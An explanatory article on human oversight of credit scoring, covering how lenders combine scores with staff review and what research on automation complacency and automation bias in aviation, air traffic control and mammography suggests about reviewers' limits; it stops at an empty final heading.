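# Automation bias, complacency and the limits of human oversight of credit scoring

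## How do people and scoring models share a lending decision?

A credit score ranks loan applicants by their estimated chance of not repaying. Lenders use it to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. Human oversight of credit scoring means having people check the model that produces the score or the decisions based on it. For example, an employee might read the file before the money goes out, or a team might test the model once a year. Regulators and courts often count on these people to catch the model's mistakes. Since the 1980s, psychologists who study automation have found that people check reliable machines too little and often follow them when the machines are wrong. How much this matters in lending depends on what the employee sees and when.

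### From application to repayment

Suppose a nurse in Germany wants to borrow 12,000 euros for a car. She applies online or at a branch, and she or an adviser enters her income, rent and debts into a form. The bank adds data from her account and buys a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from many firms. In Germany this is usually SCHUFA. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), puts the number of people in SCHUFA's files at about 68 million, nearly the whole adult population. The bank's software uses all this information to estimate the risk of the loan, then compares the estimate with cut-offs, the thresholds that management has set for approving and refusing applications.

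The employee then sees a recommendation in traffic-light colours, according to *Crediting Humans*, a study of German consumer lending by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025). Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red that they should reject it. Yellow means that the result is indecisive, so the file goes to a credit analyst (the banks say "risk analyst"), who reviews it individually and can decide largely independently of the recommendation.

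If the bank lends to the nurse, her repayment record helps to build the next version of the model. A refused applicant leaves no such record, so a lender that wrongly turned her away will never learn of the mistake from its own books. Upstart, an American company that scores applicants for banks and credit unions, describes in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) how it added data on people who had applied to it and then borrowed elsewhere. Accuracy rose everywhere, but the company says the gain was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. It gives no baseline, so the ratio shows where the added data helped most but not how much accuracy improved.

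### A scorecard and a big-data model

A scorecard is a short list of facts with points attached to each. The new SCHUFA score is a scorecard with twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999. A high total indicates creditworthiness, according to Biallo (2026), a German consumer-finance publisher. According to Expatica, a guide for foreign residents, the criteria include the age of the oldest bank account, time at the current address and recent loan enquiries, and a record free of payment defaults earns up to 264 points.

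An invented example shows the arithmetic. Everyone starts with 500 points. The nurse gets 60 for two years without a missed payment, 35 because her income comfortably covers the instalment and 20 for five years at one address, and loses 15 for two recent loan enquiries. Her total is 600. Suppose the lender has calibrated the card so that at 600 points fifty borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and every 20 points doubles those odds:

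odds of repayment = 50 × 2^((score − 600)/20)

Suppose the bureau has her address wrong and she loses the 20 points. Her score falls to 580, where the odds are 25 to 1, and her estimated chance of default rises from about 2% to about 4%. If the lender approves scores from 590 upwards and refers those between 560 and 590, this error moves her from approval (green) to referral (yellow), and anyone with the scorecard can trace the change.

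A big-data scoring model is a machine-learned model that uses hundreds or thousands of variables, many from outside the credit record. The World Bank lists real-time transactions, behavioural and attitudinal variables and network indicators among the inputs of algorithmic scoring. One common design adds up many small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no tests. In one tree, a balance below 50 euros at the end of the month might raise the estimated risk slightly if the applicant also applied at three in the morning, and lower it slightly if a salary always arrives the next day. With 500 trees of eight end points each, the model holds 4,000 numbers, and one applicant's score is the sum of 500 of them. The model might again estimate the nurse's risk at 4%, but her low balance is not worth a fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the rest of her file. Someone has to correct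 a wrong entry and run the model again to find out how it affected her score.

A model can use machine learning without being a big-data model in this sense, for example a tree model that uses thirty credit bureau variables. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) summarises workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) held with 13 banks already using AI, and reports that these banks mainly use tree-based models for credit scoring. The German lenders in Züger and colleagues' study used neither machine learning nor big data. Interviewees there described rule-based software whose rules came from management.

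### Where people enter

People influence the score before the model calculates it. When a front-desk adviser helps the nurse fill in the form, the adviser in effect decides what information the model will have about her. One banking expert complained to Züger and colleagues that online forms have no free-text field, so an unusual situation may never get into the data.

Lenders can involve people in different ways after applications are scored. For example, software might mark 600 of 1,000 applications green, 250 red and 150 yellow. If a loan officer (a credit analyst who also makes the lending decision) must approve every case, the officer has to read all 1,000 files and can attempt a real-time check on each, which means checking the individual score before the decision takes effect. If people intervene only in exceptions, they read just the 150 yellow ones. No one then sees a mistake that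 produced a clear green or red unless an adviser notices something odd or the applicant complains.

Aggregate monitoring is the statistical testing of a model over many applications or loans. The person doing it may read no files at all. They might compare the 18 defaults the model predicted among the 600 green loans with the 30 that occurred. This can reveal that the model is too optimistic, but it comes too late to help any of those borrowers. Model validation is also part of this kind of oversight. The banks in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) described expert reviews of a model's parameters during development and regular monitoring afterwards, and none let a model keep learning once it was in use.

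When an applicant complains, a person gets involved at the end of the process. The consumer federation vzbv collected cases from consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, after SCHUFA introduced its new score. One man who wanted to correct the recorded age of his address was told he would first have to pay for an official certificate of residence. Another asked for a review of his score and was told only that it was correct and could not be changed. These cases show that an applicant can reach someone and still not get a review, but the federation chose striking ones, so they don't show how often this happens.

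Banks use the phrase "human in the loop" for most of these arrangements. Nine banks in the workshops answered the ECB's question about the human role in credit scoring. Four said that AI supports the decision without making it, one reported manual review of AI decisions, one reported no human in the loop, and three chose "other". For some banks the phrase meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked, which may help the customer but isn't a check on the score.

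### What the German study found

Züger and colleagues studied what gives these people real influence in German consumer lending, for loans of up to about one million euros. They drew a first map of the actors and systems involved from a literature search, then revised it after a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups. Finally, they held 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten worked for lenders, and the other nine worked elsewhere, such as in debt counselling, at SCHUFA or at the German financial regulator, BaFin.

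The employees closest to the decision were the front-desk adviser, who entered the applicant's circumstances into the system, and the credit analyst, who handled the yellow cases. Both sometimes worked around the software. An adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the rating system recorded him as having no income. In another case, a colleague processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Such cases depend on soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into numbers. An override is an employee's decision that departs from the model's recommendation, in either direction.

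The same freedom can hurt applicants. One adviser described colleagues who refuse a sound customer because another firm in the same line of business once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard of a lender that turns down loans when an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything in the file looks good.

It is less clear how much freedom front-desk staff have. According to the paper, both groups have a mandate to overrule recommendations. But according to the research institute's own summary, HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), front-desk staff have no authority to decide where the data are clear and act only in exceptional cases. If the summary is right, a mistaken red light is reviewed only when an adviser recognises the applicant's case as exceptional.

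Züger and colleagues sort the influences on these employees into external conditions (such as the law or a shortage of skilled staff), seven factors related to people and seven related to the technology. Several concern what employees stand to gain or lose by disagreeing with the recommendation. A bonus tied to accurate forecasts encourages caution, while one tied to loan volume may not. Employees who fear consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Other factors concern what employees know about the software. Some who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. Even experts close to lending sometimes greatly overestimated what it could do. Data quality, screen design and how the bank records and corrects system errors also matter.

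These findings come from experienced people's accounts of their own work. The study did not count overrides or compare default rates, and it leaves the comparison with full automation to later research. The factors are best read as plausible influences of unknown strength. Determining whether loan officers' overrides improve on the model would require outcome data.

### What the person is there for

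A lender may also want a person in the process for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require human involvement rarely state its purpose, which makes it impossible to judge whether the requirement works. They list nine roles, and one person can fill several at once. The lending examples here are illustrative.

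| Role | Purpose | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt to circumstances, counter bias | An analyst notices that the bureau has confused two people |
| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Staff assess applications by hand during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | An adviser explains a refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person | The applicant can put her case to someone |
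| Accountability | Have someone who answers for the outcome | A loan officer signs each approval |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | A policy document names a reviewer, whatever the reviewer does |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A required signature delays payment by a day |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A bank keeps approval posts in its branches |
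| Interface | Connect the system with its users | An adviser helps to complete the form |

Züger and colleagues found that the list did not quite fit German lending. They added a role for special cases that the software cannot represent, and they widened the resilience role to cover the yellow light, when the software is working normally but passes an uncertain case to a person.

Crootof and colleagues argue that a person in the accountability role can fairly answer for a decision if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, the employee becomes a "liability sponge", a term they take from M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes legal and moral blame without real control over the outcome. The employee is also a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, when the blame would otherwise fall on the system and the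 people who built or bought it. A loan officer who must sign 200 approvals a day, based on scores she cannot examine, would be in that position.

A reviewer whose job is to correct errors may still leave many uncorrected. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the purely automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect, but a 44% error rate suggests that their review was not an adequate safeguard.

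### How much lending runs without a person

Online lenders already automate a very high share of their lending. Upstart (2026) reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". That doesn't rule out intervention by its partner banks, and the figure covers only loans made, not applications refused. Euromoney's *Awards for Excellence national winners 2026* (2026) reports that 93% of applications to the German online lender Auxmoney went from eligibility check to pay-out without human intervention in 2025, and that 94% of approved loans cleared automatically. It is unclear which applications the 93% figure is based on, since refused applications never reach pay-out, and both figures come from an award citation rather than an audit.

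Established banks report more human involvement. In the ECB workshops, people made the credit decisions with AI support, except for small retail loans. The ECB describes these loans as "sometimes" automated in one passage and "often" automated in another. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. In conference slides on fintech supervision, Cometa also says that banks build human oversight into credit committees, while fintech lenders often limit it to escalated cases.

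The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses and fully autonomous decisions in only 2%, but it counted uses of every kind across finance, and a single use could decide any number of loans. None of these figures gives a share for consumer lending as a whole. They do suggest that loan size and type of lender matter a great deal, and that online specialists now normally decide small loans without involving an employee.

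Sources differ on how widely lenders use generative AI, the technology behind language models, in credit scoring. No bank in the ECB workshops, held between May and August 2025, used it for this purpose. The banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. The World Bank, writing about digital lenders, says many scoring algorithms now incorporate it, but gives no count. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative AI and agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own.

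None of this shows how many lenders use such tools to prepare credit files, for instance by summarising payslips and bank statements for an analyst. The practice would matter for oversight even where a person still decides, because an analyst who reads only the summary depends on one automated system for the evidence and on another for the score.

### Names for the ways checking fails

*Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021) takes researchers' terms for what goes wrong when people work with automation and applies them to credit scoring. It draws largely on the work of the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

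Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, so that failures go unnoticed. Suppose an analyst must open twenty green files a day. After months without a problem, she opens only two a day, and she doesn't notice when a software fault records yearly incomes as monthly ones for a week.

Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. A loan officer shows it when they treat the red light on the screen as the answer and don't read the nurse's payslips on the desk. This is automation bias even if the light is right, because the bias lies in how the officer reached the decision, but it does damage when the light is wrong.

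An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an applicant submits a forged payslip, the software marks the file green, and the loan officer pays out the loan without spotting the forgery. The officer would have spotted it if the file had been marked yellow. Either complacency or automation bias can cause omission errors.

A commission error is acting on machine advice that is wrong. For example, the bureau confuses the nurse with someone with the same name who defaulted, and the light turns red. The loan officer refuses her application, even though the date of birth on it doesn't match the one in the bureau's record.

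## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

An analyst who opens two green files a day instead of twenty may just be busy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and traced it to how people divide their attention. It appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one. She attends less to the automated task because it nearly always goes right without her watching, while the manual tasks go wrong as soon as she neglects them. If she misses a failure, she may never find out, and a day with no apparent failures gives her another reason to check less.

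The term "complacency" comes from aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defines it as self-satisfaction that can lead to poor vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) summarises an analysis of 143 incidents from this system between 1986 and 1992. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task distracted people. The analysis counted over-reliance on automation as a separate, less frequent cause. Incident reports can't show how often people fail to monitor, but these fit competing work as an explanation better than blind faith in machines.

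### Four gauges and two other jobs

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each person did three tasks at once: keeping a drifting target centred in a window with a joystick, switching pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervising software that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

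On the gauges described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a needle shifted away from the centre of its scale sixteen times every ten minutes. If the software caught the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it in four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, and warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

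The software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%) for one group of participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for another. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability detected 33% of the faults that the software missed, while those with varying reliability detected 82%. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes.

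The groups had been about equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so neglect of other work does not explain why the people whose software varied in reliability caught more faults.

The researchers were surprised to find that reliability made no significant difference among participants whose software stayed constant. People whose software missed seven faults in every block overlooked about the same share of those faults as people whose software missed two. Whether the software behaved consistently did matter. The 1992 report explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device on first meeting it, and repeating the same experience reinforces that view. The view can't settle when the software changes every ten minutes. The finding doesn't make reliability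 irrelevant, because even the better software missed one fault in eight, and many real systems fail far less often.

Judging roughly from the averages, participants and software together may have caught more faults when the software was less reliable on average. Software that always caught 14 of the 16 faults left two, and a participant who detected 33% of those would bring the total to about 14.7, or 92%. The software whose reliability varied caught only 11.5 on average, but a participant who detected 82% of the remaining 4.5 would bring the total to about 15.2, or 95%.

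For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automation without warning to simulate a total breakdown. Participants who had worked with software of constant reliability improved but still detected fewer faults than the others.

In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the software's reliability varied, so the faults were easy to see when people had no other task.

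### A study that found no complacency

A few years earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had looked for complacency and not found it. They sat 40 students in front of a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. A computer aid announced such pairs to half the students, but it missed two pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

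The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of these 40 misses (87.5%). The 20 without it caught the same events 36 times out of 40 (90%).

These students had no drifting target to track and no fuel tanks to manage. They also had to look for a second kind of problem, three Xs in place of an altitude, but it appeared in the same blocks of numbers, so searching for one problem meant looking where the other would appear. The result agrees with that of the second gauge experiment and suggests that a reliable aid does little harm when watching is a person's only job. As a further explanation, Thackray and Touchstone noted that they had told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of the task, and that students usually took such tasks seriously.

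The reaction times do show slight complacency. When the aid failed for the first time, students who relied on it took an average of 28 seconds to notice, compared with 14 seconds for students without it. At the second failure the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to tell apart. The delay rarely mattered because each problem stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. Under the ten-second limit used in the gauge experiments, many of the late detections could have been misses.

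### Rare failures and tired watchers

The students without an aid also got slower, taking an average of 19.8 seconds to spot a pair in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Complacency cannot explain this, because they had no automation to rely on. Psychologists call it the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection the longer a person keeps watch. It affected only the difficult comparisons, and the students found the three Xs as quickly at the end as at the beginning.

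The rarity of faults causes a different problem, which exists from the first minute. Someone who expects almost no faults tends to search less thoroughly and to want stronger evidence before calling something a fault. Suppose one green loan file in 200 is wrong and an analyst reads 100 a week. The chance that a week brings no faulty file is 0.995^100, or about 61%. A break may restore a tired analyst, but it won't make faulty files more common. If she misses a week's only faulty file, that week looks the same to her as one with no faults.

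Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied the effects of rare failures and long monitoring periods together, in an experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey's review covers. Their software failed only once in a half-hour session, which is closer to real automation than several failures every ten minutes. Many participants who also had the tracking and fuel tasks missed the failure. Fewer people noticed it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The failure was equally rare in both cases, so the difference reflects how long people had been monitoring.

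A slow loss of accuracy is harder to notice than a single clear fault. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) uses data from 60 people who judged whether an aid had become less reliable over up to 100 trials. The reliability of some aids fell by 5 or 10 percentage points from a starting level of 75% or 90%. In 20 trials, a fall from 90% to 85% raises the average number of errors from two to three, a change that even a perfectly attentive person could not tell from bad luck.

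### Looking at a fault and missing it

Complacency is only partly a matter of where people look, so a lender can't cure it just by putting the right information in front of them. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. Recordings of their eye movements showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often.

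Other experimenters laid the gauges over the tracking window, so that participants had both in view whenever they used the joystick. They still missed failures that they would have caught when monitoring by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey take this as evidence that a person can look straight at a fault without noticing it, because their mind is on something else. In a bank, software can record that an analyst kept a file open for three minutes, but that doesn't prove she checked it. A record of only five seconds would be good evidence that she didn't.

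### Experts and trusting people

The controllers were fully qualified, so inexperience cannot explain their misses. Pilots in flight simulations also missed automation failures. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let software do one of their tasks. A third of the pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing. The rest did not, so expertise may help some people, but a bank can't count on it. A loan officer with twenty years' experience knows more about borrowers than a beginner, but may also have spent many of those years using software that gave no visible trouble.

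There is only weak evidence that people who trust machines too much are to blame for lapses in checking. Most of it rests on a questionnaire that measures "complacency potential" by asking people to rate 20 statements, such as that automatic teller machines save time compared with a bank teller. Gawron reports a 2001 study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave this questionnaire to 40 students and then tested them on a simulation with tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks. Students who scored above the median on the questionnaire did worse at monitoring the automation.

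However, the high scorers also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand. Their complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with one about how easily they get bored. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly identify people who are easily distracted, whatever they think of machines. A lender that used it to select sceptical reviewers might only be selecting attentive ones, which would still be useful. The gauge experiments also give reason to doubt that people stop checking mainly because the software has earned their trust. If that were the main cause, people whose software missed seven faults in sixteen should have watched it much more closely.

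### Is complacency a "folk model"?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that people mistake for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence can refute these models and that people too easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

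Suppose a bank wants to know why an analyst accepted a forged payslip. The investigator reports that she had become complacent, but his only reason for saying so is that she accepted the forgery. The explanation is circular, and the bank still doesn't know whether she had too many files or a screen that hid the evidence. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do.

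Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied that the critics had ignored a large body of experiments. They defended the concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They wrote that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and can test predictions about them. This supports the concept of complacency only indirectly, since someone could accept the other three and still find complacency too vague.

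The dispute continued after Parasuraman and Manzey published their attention-based model. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) objected that the model links complacency to a loss of situation awareness, and recalled the psychologist John Flach's warning that such explanations are circular.

Dekker and Hollnagel are right that many accident investigators infer complacency from the accident it is supposed to explain. Their criticism applies less to the gauge experiments, where the researchers set the software's reliability themselves and predicted that people using software with constant reliability would miss more faults. The prediction would have failed if both groups had detected the same share. The researchers also measured what people did, as Dekker and Hollnagel recommend. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces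 several of the main findings on a computer, including the effects of varying reliability and task complexity. It does so with a network of simple connected units, which has no self-satisfaction to explain the results.

Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its real failure rate warrants, so a researcher must know how much monitoring is warranted before calling someone complacent. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that it can be rational to check a reliable machine only occasionally, so a single missed failure does not prove complacency.

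Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since broadened their argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, complaining that their field treats variation in human behaviour as a fault to remove, although systems often work only because people adapt. The adviser in the German study adapted in this way by recognising that severance pay would support a customer until his pension began. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 the irony that a company installs automation because it does the job more reliably than a person, then asks a person to make sure that it works.

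### From gauges to loan files

Researchers disagree about how well laboratory findings on automation carry over to complex workplaces. Part of the dispute concerns the "lumberjack effect", in which automating more of a task helps more while the system works but hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) questioned whether this effect applies in such workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues answered in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that their critics had not properly tested it. Neither side studied lending, so any comparison with reviewing loan files depends on how similar the tasks are.

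Green files most resemble the gauges in the experiments. The "OK" light stayed on when the software missed a fault, and a wrongly approved application is marked green, just like a sound one. An employee who spot-checks green files between phone calls and appointments has competing tasks, as the participants did. If the bank leaves its scoring model unchanged between updates, the model's reliability may also seem constant to her. Participants working under these conditions caught only a third of the failures. That figure doesn't carry over to lending, but it is a good reason not to assume that spot checks catch most mistakes.

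Yellow files are different because the software has already marked them as uncertain, and reviewing them is the analyst's main task. If the bank gives her enough time, her situation is closer to that of the people who had only the gauges to watch. With a long queue and a daily target, she has to divide her attention among the files.

Loan files allow more time for checking than the gauges did. The needle went back to the centre after ten seconds, but an analyst can return to a file later or ask the applicant for another document.

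In other respects the analyst's task is harder. A participant could see that a needle was off centre, and pressing the right key returned it to centre at once. A credit score of 580 doesn't look wrong even when it is. If the analyst approves a bad loan, she may learn of it a year later, or never if another department handles defaults. A wrong refusal leaves no repayment record.

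## Why do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

People who rely on automated advice can make two kinds of error. An analyst may miss a forged payslip in a file the system marked green. A loan officer may also act on a mistake, refusing a nurse because someone with the same name once defaulted, even though the date of birth in the file would have exposed the error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both kinds of error in the 1990s. *Automation Bias* (1998), which they wrote with colleagues, describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is something like "do what the computer says", and people adopt it because it is usually right.

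Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people follow automated advice even when it is wrong. The first is that doing so saves effort. In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka said that people like to take short cuts, and a recommendation on a screen offers one. The second is that people believe the machine has superior ability and treat it as an authority. A loan officer might see that the payslips contradict the red light on her screen and assume that the software has information she doesn't. The third is shared responsibility. People clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and an officer may likewise check less because the software has already checked.

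These explanations lead to different predictions. If officers are saving effort, most of those who follow a wrong light will not have looked at the payslips. If they are deferring to the machine, they will have looked at the payslips and decided that they counted for less than the light.

### Pilots and a fire that wasn't there

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put airline crews in a simulator and gave them conflicting evidence about which of two engines was damaged. The automated display indicated one engine, while the traditional instruments suggested it was the other. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. According to Aviation Today, 75% of the crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

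The 1998 study tested 25 professional pilots one at a time on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before take-off, the experimenters reminded them that a real engine fire would also show on five other indicators. When a warning system falsely reported an engine fire during the flight, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They also missed about 55% of the faults that the automation failed to report.

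Obeying the false alarm was not necessarily foolish, since a pilot might reasonably fear an ignored fire more than an unnecessary shutdown. But it went against what these pilots believed they should do, and many of them didn't realise they had departed from their own rule. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) looks back on this study and a later one, and describes pilots who justified the shutdown by "remembering" several other indications of fire that the simulator had never displayed. She suggests that experience may make this worse, because an experienced pilot knows what a real fire looks like and fills in the missing signs.

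When lenders ask staff to write down why they agreed with a score, an officer may therefore sincerely record that the payslips looked unstable even though she never read them. To know whether she read them, the bank would need other evidence, such as which documents she opened.

### Students with perfect gauges

Neither flight study could show how many of the unannounced faults pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the same design and results. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, reported each time they passed a marker on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and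 told them what to do.

The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it was good but could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. A student who always checked the gauges and map could therefore have got everything right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid made more errors when it gave wrong instructions, following an average of 3.92 out of six, or 65%. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of the wrong instructions, and nine followed all six.

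The aid nevertheless improved overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The reported averages imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. Similarly, a lender's staff may make fewer mistakes in total if they follow a good model than if they ignore it, but still pass on most of the model's mistakes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

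The experiment also allows a rough test of the proposed causes. Overconfidence in the aid explains less than one might expect, because students underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, but the correlation was moderate (−0.44). The strongest correlation was with shared responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" followed more wrong instructions (0.66). They answered the question after the flights, though, so some may have been explaining behaviour that had other causes.

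If people check less when they share the job, a second person may not help much either. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs whose members were both responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so some may have been too busy to help. Lenders that require two signatures on a loan should not assume that a second signature halves the errors.

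### Did they look, or did they see and defer?

Skitka tested whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it and discount it, using a task in which they didn't have to look for it. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated a fault in engine one, while the gauges indicated a fault in engine two. The students made 18 choices between the two, and each time the experimenter stated how reliable each source was.

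When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. When both were equally reliable, the students split about evenly. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01. Sixty-nine other students showed no general preference in a similar problem about a car. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had probably followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges, and that they would have weighed the evidence properly if they had checked.

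That is more consistent with people saving effort than with people believing the machine is all-knowing. But the test was undemanding, because the students made imagined choices with stated percentages and had no joystick to manage and no reason to hurry. Nobody tells a loan officer that the bureau record is 99% reliable and the payslip 80%, so she has to judge this herself, and an inflated view of the software could affect her judgement. The averages also hide differences between people in the aircraft problem, where some consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges.

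### Experts reading mammograms

Students have little at stake and gauges are simple. Reading mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, is closer to reviewing loan files, because the evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree about it. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined a system in which software marked suspicious areas on the image but did not diagnose anything. A human reader then decided whether to recall the patient for more tests.

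The researchers showed 60 cases to 20 readers who worked in British breast screening. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers chose many that the software had got wrong. It had marked the right spot in ten of the cancers, and had marked nothing or the wrong place in the other 20. The readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed roughly 30% of cancers, and the researchers tried to disguise how much worse it did on these cases.

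Readers who had the software's marks recalled only 52% of the cancers. This surprised the researchers, who gave the same images without the marks to 19 other readers to check whether the cases were simply hard. The cases were hard, but the readers without marks did significantly better. The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that readers with the software recalled 21% of those cancers and readers without it recalled 46%. Where the software had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53% and 66%.

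Because the second study was an afterthought, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and differences between the groups might explain part of the result. The most obvious difference, however, should have helped the readers with the software. Twelve of those 20 were radiologists, the most highly qualified readers, compared with six of the 19 without it.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue against calling these readers complacent, partly because the effect could occur in readers who said they distrusted the software. They describe several other ways the same error can arise. When software marks many harmless spots, readers feel they must explain each mark away, which leaves them less time to search the rest of the image. A reader may also treat a missing mark as evidence of health,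 which the designers never intended. Or she may become less cautious about borderline cases. For example, she may wait to see whether the software marks a slightly suspicious shadow and let the patient go if it doesn't, even though she would have recalled that patient without the software.

Treating a missing mark as evidence can be reasonable. The software left only 27% of the healthy cases in the 2004 study unmarked, and an earlier evaluation had found that it left about 10% of cancers unmarked. At those rates, a missing mark reduces the odds of cancer to about 37% of what they were (0.10/0.27). A reader who had learned this would be right to worry less about an unmarked image, but she would go wrong on cases like those in the study, where the software performed much worse than in the earlier evaluation.

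A loan officer faces the same problem when a credit scoring model recommends approval. The recommendation is evidence that the applicant will repay, and it would be a mistake for her to ignore it. But the strength of that evidence depends on whether the model works as well for this kind of applicant as it did for the borrowers the bank tested it on.

### When it pays not to check

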